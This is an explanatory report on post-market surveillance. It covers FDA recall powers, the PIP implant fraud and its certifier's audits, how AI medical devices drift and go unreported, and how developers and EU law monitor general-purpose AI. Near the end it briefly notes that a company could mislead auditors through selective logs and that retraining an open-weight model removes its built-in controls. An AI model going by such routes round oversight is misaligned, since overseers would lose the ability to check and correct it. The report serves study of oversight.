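A regulator that acts earlier will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from a mistake depends on what it asks people to do. Removing a working implant would be a serious mistake, because revision surgery carries a risk of death and the new joint is more likely to fail. But a regulator can stop new hip implantations without telling anyone to have an existing implant removed.

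Stopping new operations with the XL would have done patients little harm in this case, because Australian surgeons had 72 combinations of stem and cup in common use. Even if the warning about the XL had only a one in five chance of being right, switching 1,000 patients to an average hip would have prevented about 12 repeat operations on average. A false alarm would mainly have hurt DePuy, which would have lost sales of a sound product.

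The same reasoning doesn't apply to a ventilator or a heart pump that has no good substitute, because patients may die without it. Even a justified recall can do harm if it stays open too long. A trade association told GAO that patients may choose a less helpful treatment because a device still has an open recall, even after the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

### Recall powers that nobody uses

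Medical device recalls in the United States still depend heavily on the manufacturer. All the recalls in GAO's December 2025 audit were voluntary, and FDA has not ordered one since 1992. The four devices it has forced off the market were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

To order a recall, FDA must first find a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. It then orders the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. FDA can require a recall only after the manufacturer has had an opportunity for a hearing. Officials told GAO that the process takes a lot of time and staff.

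Defenders of the voluntary system say that FDA's power to order recalls works even when FDA doesn't use it. GAO itself found that manufacturers almost always start a recall before FDA has to order one. Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), lawyers who advise device companies, write in *Recalls* that in their experience manufacturers usually reach an agreement with FDA, which can also put pressure on them by issuing its own public warning. The ASR case in Australia supports this view, since Johnson & Johnson withdrew the hip soon after TGA told the company to justify further sales.

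But a threat works only if the company expects the regulator to carry it out, and FDA has not carried one out for over 30 years. The recall figures don't show how often FDA threatened companies, or how long a dangerous device stayed in use while FDA and the company talked. In one case that officials described to GAO, FDA wanted a device removed and the manufacturer wanted only to change the instructions. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences.

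FDA has even less control over how a company carries out a voluntary recall, because it cannot impose changes to the plan. Officials described companies that refused to issue a press notice, or that told doctors about a problem but not patients. FDA can take over the plan by ordering a mandatory recall, but it must then complete the whole slow procedure, even if it only wants to change a letter.

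FDA also lacks the staff to check whether recalls work. Officials told GAO that they often don't read manufacturers' progress reports or visit hospitals to confirm that recalled devices have been removed. FDA's policy is to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing it, once officials agree the company has done everything reasonable. It missed that target for 74% of the recalls it closed, up from 51% in an earlier GAO audit of recalls from 2005 to 2009. For the most serious recalls, FDA took an average of 263 working days, about a year, to close them after the manufacturer had finished.

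Most of the delay in closing a recall may be paperwork, so a late closure doesn't prove that anyone was still using a faulty device. But until someone checks, FDA has only the manufacturer's word that the recall is complete. FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff and had arranged a contract for a fourth, but the federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the hires, and the contract was cancelled. As Newberger and colleagues point out, the audited period ended before that year's staff cuts, so the situation is probably worse now.

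### What has changed by late 2026

GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees FDA, work out how many recall staff FDA needs and whether FDA needs power over voluntary recall plans. The department agreed to the first recommendation, but as of May 2026, GAO's page on the audit still listed the second as under consideration. Bills to modernise FDA's recall notices were in congressional committees when the audit came out.

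The clearest improvement is that FDA now warns the public sooner about some recalls. In November 2024 it began piloting "early alerts", which it publishes for some potentially high-risk recalls before deciding how serious the recall is. That decision took an average of 32 working days for the most dangerous recalls in 2024. In one GAO example, the alert came three working days after the manufacturer began its recall. FDA was still issuing these alerts in November 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). The alerts cover devices that a company is already removing or correcting, so they would not have helped ASR patients in the years before DePuy agreed to act.

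## Can a certifier paid by the manufacturer catch a hidden fault?

Australia relied on a private company's certificate when it let the ASR hip onto its market, and the EU relies on its notified bodies in the same way. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, audited the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) six times while PIP was using unauthorised silicone, and approved the company's quality system each time.

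### How PIP passed its audits

PIP's certificates covered implants filled with medical gel from NuSil, an American supplier. Criminal investigators established that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment from France's supreme court, the Cour de cassation. PIP made this gel itself from industrial silicone.

PIP sold its silicone implants in 71 countries. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the number of women affected at about 300,000, while Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, put it at 400,000 to 500,000. A British report in 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as other implants. Afssaps, the French regulator at the time, described tests of the gel in its *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012). The tests found that the gel was an irritant but did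 not find that it damaged DNA. The French government still told surgeons to offer removal to women without symptoms.

TÜV first visited PIP in 1996. After PIP changed its gel, TÜV's auditors came in November 2003, November 2004, March 2006, September 2007, February 2009 and January 2010. The last visit ended seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the fraud.

PIP paid TÜV to check its quality system, the written procedures for ordering materials, making the product and inspecting it. TÜV also reviewed the implants' design file. Its auditors read documents, questioned staff and followed a few batches through the records. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the company's role was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products". French law allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits and run tests, but TÜV always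 told PIP when it was coming.

This kind of audit is good at catching careless mistakes, such as a delivery that a worker forgot to record, but bad at catching forgery, because a forged record can match the procedure perfectly. PIP gave the auditors batch files and manufacturing instructions that named the NuSil gel, and deleted its purchases of other gel from its database. When staff learned that an audit was coming, they hid the unauthorised materials.

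### What sent inspectors to the factory

Injury reports gave the French regulator only a weak signal. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported 78 ruptures among about 73,000 PIP silicone implants sold in France, or 0.11%. This rate was higher than most other brands' but slightly lower than Sebbin's.

PIP had reported another 370 ruptures, which would have raised its rate to 0.61%. The regulator left these out of its comparison because only two of the seven other manufacturers reported such events, and it attributed PIP's high figure to over-reporting. This was a reasonable way to compare brands, but it excluded more than four fifths of the known ruptures.

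A surgeon in Marseille began reporting ruptured PIP implants in July 2008, emailed the regulator that November about the quality of two manufacturers' implants, and sent a registered letter in October 2009. The regulator replied in March 2010. According to Mediapart, a French news site, an internal report concluded that the regulator could have acted earlier and spared 6,000 to 10,000 French women the implants.

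In November 2009, an expert adviser to the regulator forwarded photographs of containers at PIP that held something other than NuSil gel. A former employee had taken the evidence outside the company, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. But the regulator's inspection unit didn't suspect fraud when it arranged a visit for 16 March 2010, and it gave PIP five days' notice. The inspector received a photograph only the day before the visit.

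The first day of the inspection went well for PIP. On the second, the inspectors saw containers through the factory fence with labels they did not recognise. By the time they had walked round to them, the labels had gone, one inspector told the criminal court, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. They eventually found labels for Silop, an industrial silicone oil. Mas, who founded PIP, and a colleague said the company had used the oil to make a thousand samples. The inspectors estimated that there had been nine tonnes of it, which would have been nine kilos per implant if that explanation were true.

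An earlier article in the newspaper says that PIP was expecting the inspector at its other site that day, so the announced inspection succeeded when the inspector departed from the schedule. Its success also depended on the tip-off. The inspector told the court that the fraud might have stayed hidden without the photographs.

### The gel that PIP did not buy

An inspector could also have found the fraud without searching the factory, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. PIP had deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel, but it had not falsified its records of NuSil purchases. These fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004. Yet it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined.

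If each implant held 300 grams of gel, PIP needed six tonnes in 2004, its busiest year. Purchases had already collapsed by then, and it is hard to see how old stock could have met that need.

TÜV argued in court that this comparison was much harder than it sounds. It said its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of materials, separate the silicone implants from PIP's other products, and allow for stock and cancelled orders, and that nobody would do this without already suspecting something. Detecting a 10% shortfall would take that much work, but noticing that a company had bought none of its main ingredient for a year would take much less.

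TÜV's auditors had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. They had checked PIP's purchasing department during their visits between November 2004 and February 2009. The supreme court accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that should have led to an unannounced visit, and that simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

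### Was TÜV negligent, a victim, or both?

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, so injured women sued TÜV. Euronews (2021) reported that a TÜV lawyer suggested the women had made TÜV a scapegoat because it was solvent. French courts took opposite views of TÜV's conduct for a decade.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | At fault |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault; reverses the 2013 ruling |
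| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | At fault, in later claims |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make surprise visits, but a duty to act on evidence |
| October 2018 | French supreme court | Quashes the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not at fault |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | At fault |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | At fault, but only from September 2006 |
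| May 2023 | French supreme court | At fault; sends the remaining questions to Lyon |

TÜV paid €5.8 million to victims after the 2013 judgment, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. When the appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, hundreds of women faced having to repay the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

The EU ruling came from a German case in which Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, sought €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must act when it has evidence that a device might not comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explains that the court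 also saw certification as meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a certifier must compensate them.

The rule that a certifier need not read purchasing records until it has evidence of a problem is awkward in a case like PIP's, where the evidence was in those records. The French supreme court could avoid this difficulty because TÜV's auditors had admitted checking the purchasing department. Oddly, an auditor who had never opened the records might have had a better defence.

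The February 2021 ruling in Aix-en-Provence was stricter, holding that the certifier had to check where raw materials came from, particularly for products already suspected of being risky (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents didn't establish that they had received the certified model. Poor device records therefore made it harder for patients to claim compensation.

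In 2023 the supreme court upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault but not the period for which it was held responsible. The Aix court had counted from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the supreme court also quashed the Versailles ruling and the September 2006 start date set in Paris. The Lyon appeal court does not appear to have published a ruling on the remaining questions by December 2026. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes 13 women who won fuller awards, averaging €16,555 each.

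German courts have consistently sided with TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that they dismissed claims against the company in more than 240 decisions, the last in September 2023, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. A patient's chance of compensation has therefore depended heavily on where she sued, even though every claim concerned the same audits.

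TÜV's strongest point is that criminal courts ruled in 2013, 2016 and 2018 that it was a victim of PIP's fraud. It had filed a complaint against PIP, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) explains. Mas received a four-year prison sentence. TÜV also says it never knew of anything suggesting the implants were faulty, and the Versailles court agreed.

TÜV could have been careless even if PIP deceived it. The criminal courts were deciding what PIP had done to TÜV, while the civil courts had to decide whether a competent certifier would have noticed. The purchasing records are good evidence that it would have.

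### What an audit needs to find deception

The French courts and the French regulator disagreed about whether a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. The Aix court held that it necessarily would have, because staff hid the gel only after hearing that an audit was coming. The regulator thought this was "not evident", given how well PIP had organised the deception. The regulator had some interest in this view, since it had not itself inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010. The vanishing labels show that staff could hide things within minutes, but they couldn't make the containers disappear, so a surprise visit would probably have given a curious auditor something to ask about.

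Testing the implants would have been more reliable, provided the auditor chose them. Suppose half the implants in a warehouse contain the wrong gel. Five picked at random will include at least one faulty implant 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and a laboratory can then compare its gel with the one in the design file. If the manufacturer picks the five, the test may miss the fault. In 2001, before the fraud began, the French regulator asked PIP to send it five implants for testing. At the 2010 inspection, the inspector took the samples personally and sealed them.

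Auditors also need records that the company does not control. PIP's own records of its purchases from NuSil were accurate, but a more careful fraudster would have invented some deliveries. PIP would have needed NuSil's help to deceive an auditor who telephoned NuSil to check. The French regulator recommended routinely comparing raw materials with finished products and checking what the company paid for the materials, because a suspiciously low price can be a sign of poor quality. An AI company could similarly mislead an outside auditor if it chose which usage logs to hand over.

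The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays it, so a certifier that asks hostile questions risks losing a client to a more relaxed competitor. But the supreme court found only that TÜV had been careless, not that it had ignored evidence to keep PIP's business. The French regulator, which PIP neither chose nor paid, also missed the fraud for years, so TÜV's fees probably don't explain the whole failure. The regulator's inspectors had found weak checks on raw materials at PIP in June 2001 and wrote that they would verify the corrections at the next inspection, which took place almost nine years later. In 2009 the regulator had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for several thousand device companies.

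A better way of paying auditors would therefore have helped only if they also had the time and a duty to look for hidden faults. The change in payment might have mattered most when an auditor had a small doubt, since following it up means extra work that the client doesn't want.

Liability could offset the manufacturer's influence by making a missed fraud expensive for the certifier. The threat is weak if compensation takes more than a decade and depends on the country. The law firm CMS's commentary on the 2013 judgment, *French PIP/TÜV decision*, predicted that liability would also make certification slower and more expensive, with manufacturers and eventually patients paying for it.

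### What EU law changed

The European Commission first acted in 2013, with a recommendation meant to correct frequent shortcomings in notified bodies' audits. According to CMS, that year's measures covered unannounced inspections, checks on samples and conflicts of interest.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made unannounced audits compulsory. Notified bodies must carry out at least one every five years and test a sample of devices or of the manufacturing process. For the highest-risk devices, the Regulation also calls for a check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the quantities of finished products, which would have exposed PIP. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, and the Regulation did not give patients a common European right to claim compensation from the certifier.

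If surprise visits came exactly five years apart, a new fraud would run for two and a half years on average before the next visit. The annual audits might catch it sooner, but the company would know when to expect them.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many frauds the new audits have caught. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that surprise visits deter fraud or that auditors still miss it. National authorities could find out more by sending their own inspectors, unannounced, to a random sample of factories that had recently passed an audit. If those inspectors often found serious faults, the certifiers' audits would not be working.

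## How well are AI medical devices monitored?

PIP's implants contained a different gel from the one in their design file, so a laboratory could have found the fault by testing a few of them. An AI device can match its design file and still become less accurate, because its results depend on the patients and equipment it is used with. American device law nonetheless treats medical AI much like hip and breast implants, with the same reporting duties and database.

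Most AI medical devices help doctors read scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 531 were for radiology, and 668 had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which seldom requires a clinical trial. The total has since passed 1,600, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

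### 943 reports in 14 years

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 823 devices to 943 reports. FDA now receives at least five times that many reports about all medical devices on an average day.

The low count doesn't show that AI devices rarely hurt anyone, because most of the reports concern a few devices. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples accounted for 319 of them, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for another 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four most-reported types of device have only 776 reports between them, or 82%. Either way, MAUDE contains very little about the hundreds of tools that read scans.

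A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

In MAUDE, reporters classed 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the Dario monitor, but neither reporter attributed the death to it.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. Reports on other devices usually omit it too, but the omission matters more for AI, because a tool that works in one hospital can fail in another. If five reports of missed tumours all came from hospitals with the same scanner, an analyst would know to investigate the scanner first, but nobody could find that pattern in MAUDE without the locations.

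One of the injury reports shows how an AI error comes to light. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow test, in which software helps to assess the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed one of its analysts, not the software. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own product, and the error was discovered only because the patient became ill enough to need another test.

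### Faults that no single case reveals

The duty to report dangerous malfunctions works for a ventilator that stops, but many AI faults don't look like malfunctions. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. About 20 of them should be healthy, so a single healthy patient isn't necessarily evidence of an error. But if only 30 of the 100 have the disease, something is wrong. Babic and colleagues use this example to show that some faults exist only at the level of a group, while the reporting form covers one patient at a time.

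The same problem hides errors that mainly affect one group. A skin cancer tool that has learned to look for contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly flag harmless moles more often in pale patients. Every screening tool produces some false alarms, so each case would look ordinary, and only a comparison between groups would show the bias.

People may also never trace a wrong reading back to the tool. If software misses a small tumour and a doctor finds it a year later, everyone may assume the tumour is new. If someone checks the old scan, they may blame the radiologist who also looked at it. Doctors who ignore a tool because it is unhelpful also have no particular reason to tell anyone.

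Drift is a fall in a model's performance caused by changes in the conditions around it. For example, a tool might find 95% of cancers in patients under 65 and 75% in older patients. If the hospital begins to treat an older population, the tool will find a smaller share of cancers overall, even though its software hasn't changed.

| | Cancers in under-65s | Cancers in older patients | Found by the tool | Missed |
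|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 800 | 200 | 910 | 90 |
| Two years later | 500 | 500 | 850 | 150 |

The tool now misses two thirds more cancers, although it handles each patient exactly as it would have at launch. No individual miss is a malfunction, so nobody has a reportable event. Statisticians call this kind of drift, in which the mix of patients changes, covariate shift. A new scanner can have a similar effect. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that replaces its MRI machine with one whose magnet is twice as strong. An algorithm may then do worse on the new images.

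In concept drift, the patients look the same but the link between their characteristics and their health changes. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain set of test results used to need intensive care, and a new strain of a virus raises this to 40. Given the same test results, the model still predicts 20.

### Recalls and the evidence before sale

Manufacturers have recalled about one AI device in 20. Estimates run from 4.8% to 6.3%, depending on which devices the researchers included and how they matched them to recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest figure, 60 devices out of 950. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, and 43% of these came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement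 error.

Many recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a low battery, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. They also list software recalls, including for images that could appear flipped and for a system that might bring up another patient's scan.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 2.1% of software-only products, compared with 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware. Software has no physical parts to fail, which probably explains part of the gap. But companies can also correct software through updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out such updates. Recall figures may therefore be least informative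 about software-only products, where AI matters most.

Weak testing before sale could plausibly lead to more recalls, but the two studies described here don't settle whether it does. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, but the difference became much less certain once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. They highlight a 39% higher risk of recall where information about clinical studies was missing, but the plausible range runs from 16% lower to 252% higher. They counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

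Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. The reason could equally be that large companies have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults. If so, some smaller companies have no recalls because they don't check enough for faults.

Most worryingly, Ren and colleagues found no reports in MAUDE and no safety notices on the websites of 18 European regulators for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search relied on matching product names, so it may have missed some reports or notices. Still, for about half of the recalls, someone watching both public sources would have had little chance of learning about the problem beforehand.

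Monitoring a device is harder when nobody has measured how it affects patients. Only three of the 691 public summaries that Lin and colleagues read reported patient outcomes such as survival. A later study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for published research and registered trials on every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 2025, and found only three devices that had been tested on patient outcomes. "We expected the evidence base to be thin. We did not expect three," researcher Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). The automated search may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion that most devices have not been tested this way. Without such a trial, a hospital has no baseline for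 judging whether its own patients are doing worse than they should.

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* puts the share of approved AI models with plans for surveillance after release at about 9%, a figure that writers on medical AI often cite. It seems to come from a count of 692 devices, 62 of which had FDA documents containing a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer may have a plan that the public document omits, and it must report serious injuries whether or not it has a plan. The count therefore shows that few companies publicly committed to studying their products after sale, but not that the other 91% do no monitoring.

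### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Some AI devices predict harm, such as a patient on a ward becoming critically ill. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk, meaning 50 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff respond to the warnings by treating all 100, which prevents 30 of the 50 cases. An analyst later checks the records and finds 20 cases where the model predicted 50. The model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5, even though it was accurate and useful.

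The model looks less accurate when staff respond well to its warnings. Retraining it on these records to fix the apparent error could be dangerous, because it would learn that such patients have a 20% risk and may stop warning staff about them. Staff would then stop giving the treatment that had kept the figure at 20%. The effect can also hide a real fault, because a hospital whose model has begun to overestimate risk might credit good care for the predicted cases that never occurred.

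A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model for a few months and recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Nobody acts on the warnings, so the outcomes are a fair test. But this works only before the hospital starts using the model, so it can't detect drift that happens afterwards.

Another method uses the outcomes of patients whom doctors chose not to treat. These patients are usually less ill than the rest, so a simple average of their outcomes would be misleading. Analysts correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that doctors usually treat.

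| | Patients | Left untreated | Untreated who deteriorated | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 60 | 10 | 6 | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 36 |
| Less sick | 40 | 20 | 7 | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 14 |

Of the 30 untreated patients, 13 (43%) deteriorated, which would suggest that the model overestimated the risk. With the weights, the estimate is 50 cases in 100, which matches the model's prediction. The method works only if the records include whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others. It also fails if doctors treat all the sicker patients, because then no untreated sicker patients are left to weight more heavily.

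The most reliable method is to withhold the warnings for a small group of patients chosen at random. This would be hard to justify if doctors knew the model was saving lives, but easier if nobody knows whether the warnings help. That must often be the case, because so few trials have measured patient outcomes.

Most current AI devices avoid the worst of this problem because they look for something already present, such as a fracture on an X-ray, which is there whatever the doctor does next.

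### Checking accuracy with few confirmed cases

It is hard to find out whether a tool that reads scans was correct. A hospital usually follows up the patients the tool flags and sends many of the others home, so it learns about false alarms much sooner than about misses.

The hospital can recheck a random sample of scans instead of all of them. Suppose a tool clears 9,500 scans and normally misses disease in 1% of them. A second radiologist who rereads 300 of these, chosen at random, would expect to find about three misses. The hospital decides in advance to investigate if there are seven or more. If the miss rate has risen to 3%, this check will catch the change about four times in five. If the rate is still 1%, the check will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. The hospital could also add up the misses from month to month with the cumulative sum test that researchers have applied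 to hip implants.

Other methods don't need confirmed diagnoses. Software can compare this month's patients and images with those the developer used for testing. In the cancer example, the comparison would show that older patients' share of the scans was rising, and the hospital could infer that the tool was likely to miss more cancers. But this can't detect concept drift, in which the patients look the same as before. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* says the agency's scientists are working on ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and to monitor its outputs. A separate federal programme, PRECISE-AI, is meant to produce tools that monitor and maintain medical AI automatically, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*.

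Monitoring only the algorithm would miss some problems. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* criticises current methods for neglecting the nurses, doctors and patients who deal with the system. Ren and colleagues' results support this criticism, since problems with how people used the device were the most common type recorded for recalled products.

### Who should do the monitoring?

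On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public for "practical approaches" to measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including ways to detect and correct changes over time, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Respondents disagreed about who should do this work.

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) responded to FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. It asked FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A year later, ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies and providers, put more emphasis on manufacturers in its comments to FDA. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the group called for manufacturer accountability and for plans that let a company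 agree certain software changes with FDA in advance.

Hospitals are well placed to monitor AI devices because they hold the scan, the tool's output and often the eventual diagnosis, while the manufacturer may see only the first two. But many hospitals aren't equipped to do it. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems were using AI and fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

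Even a well-equipped hospital may have too few patients to detect a decline in an AI tool's performance. Suppose its scans include 20 cancers a year and the tool should find 90% of them. The hospital would expect two misses a year, or four if the tool found only 80%. But a tool that was working normally would miss four or more in about 13% of years, so one bad year would be weak evidence of a decline. If 50 such hospitals pooled their results, the same decline would raise the expected number of misses from about 100 to about 200 a year, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

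Manufacturers can pool data from all their customers, and they understand the software. But they have the same conflict of interest that Philips had with its foam, and a gradual fall in accuracy is easier to explain away than black dust in a mask. A sensible division of work would probably have hospitals supply data on outcomes, manufacturers supply version histories and technical help, and an independent party do the comparison.

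Researchers have proposed more specific duties for companies that make these devices. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a model's training data or if the conditions of its use have changed substantially. This would help investigators explain a fall in accuracy, though a company can't report a change it hasn't noticed. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming evidence. That would give companies a strong reason to collect data, but patients could lose a useful tool because its maker was small or slow.

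Someone also needs the power to switch a device off. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals in November 2026 to decide who has that power before they buy a device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker also doubted how much protection a human reviewer gives. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that AI has read, but if the doctor only glances at each one, the hospital still won't know how many serious errors this review catches.

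### What regulators did in 2026

On 18 August 2026, almost a year after its first request for views on monitoring, FDA (2026) was still seeking them in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The paper covered monitoring after sale and proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups worried about overreach, among other things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two measures of risk but warned that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among FDA's priorities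 for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

The most practical step was a contract to monitor AI devices in hospitals, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating American hospitals and publish the results on dashboards. This is closer to active surveillance than anything MAUDE offers, and ECRI rather than the manufacturer will do the analysis. But ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available for a long time. As with voluntary registries, the hospitals that join may also have better results than those that don't.

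In August, ECRI extended its own problem-reporting network to cover AI errors, and by November it had begun to receive reports. Clinicians can now report a bad reading to someone other than the manufacturer or FDA, but only if they notice it.

In Britain, MHRA was also still working out its approach to generative AI. Its officials and FDA's discussed their plans at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Yesil's site reports a more concrete proposal for the health service, draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. Some patients would wait longer for a tool that may work well, but the health service would have a fixed deadline for reviewing the results.

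## Who monitors general-purpose AI systems after release?

Hospitals can often compare an AI tool's output with the eventual diagnosis, but nobody has comparable records for a chatbot. The developer has the transcript but rarely learns what the user did next, and a doctor who later treats that user may never hear that a chatbot was involved. The developer of a general-purpose AI system therefore notices many of the problems itself and makes most of the decisions about what to tell anyone else.

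### What developers can see

Companies that host their own models can watch them closely. Automatic filters scan requests for signs of misuse, such as asking for help with malware, and staff can then ban the account. Other tools sort conversations by subject, so analysts can see what people use a model for without reading individual chats.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 techniques for monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial service. Only Ansari rated all 20, and a second rater scored seven and agreed on five. A regulator could not necessarily rely on the technology just because it exists. Ansari concludes that it is reliable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Someone who retrains a copy of an open-weight model can remove the controls inside it.

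A developer's records can supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new version of the model raised the share to 0.18%, another 240,000 people a week would have such conversations. OpenAI could detect the change within days, but no doctor or coroner would see enough cases to notice it.

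Even OpenAI could not tell from that figure whether the new version was harming users. A rise might mean that the model was harming them, or that they found it easier to confide in. To find out, someone would have to link the conversations to what later happened to the users, and a developer doesn't normally have their health records. No law required OpenAI to publish or update the estimate.

Developers also publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These can be detailed and useful, but they cover only the misuse that the developer caught and chose to describe. A long report could mean heavy misuse or good detection.

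### What the law requires developers to report

The duties in the EU's AI Act most closely resemble those in medical device law. Article 72 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lives. Article 73 requires these companies to report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

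Having millions of users doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk under the EU AI Act. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the reports. The Commission has had the power to enforce these legal duties since August 2026.

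Training computation is an odd trigger for surveillance. Ansari points out that the EU threshold, like a similar American one that has since lapsed, does not account for how widely a model is used. A small model on a billion phones could be exempt from duties that apply to a huge model with a few thousand users.

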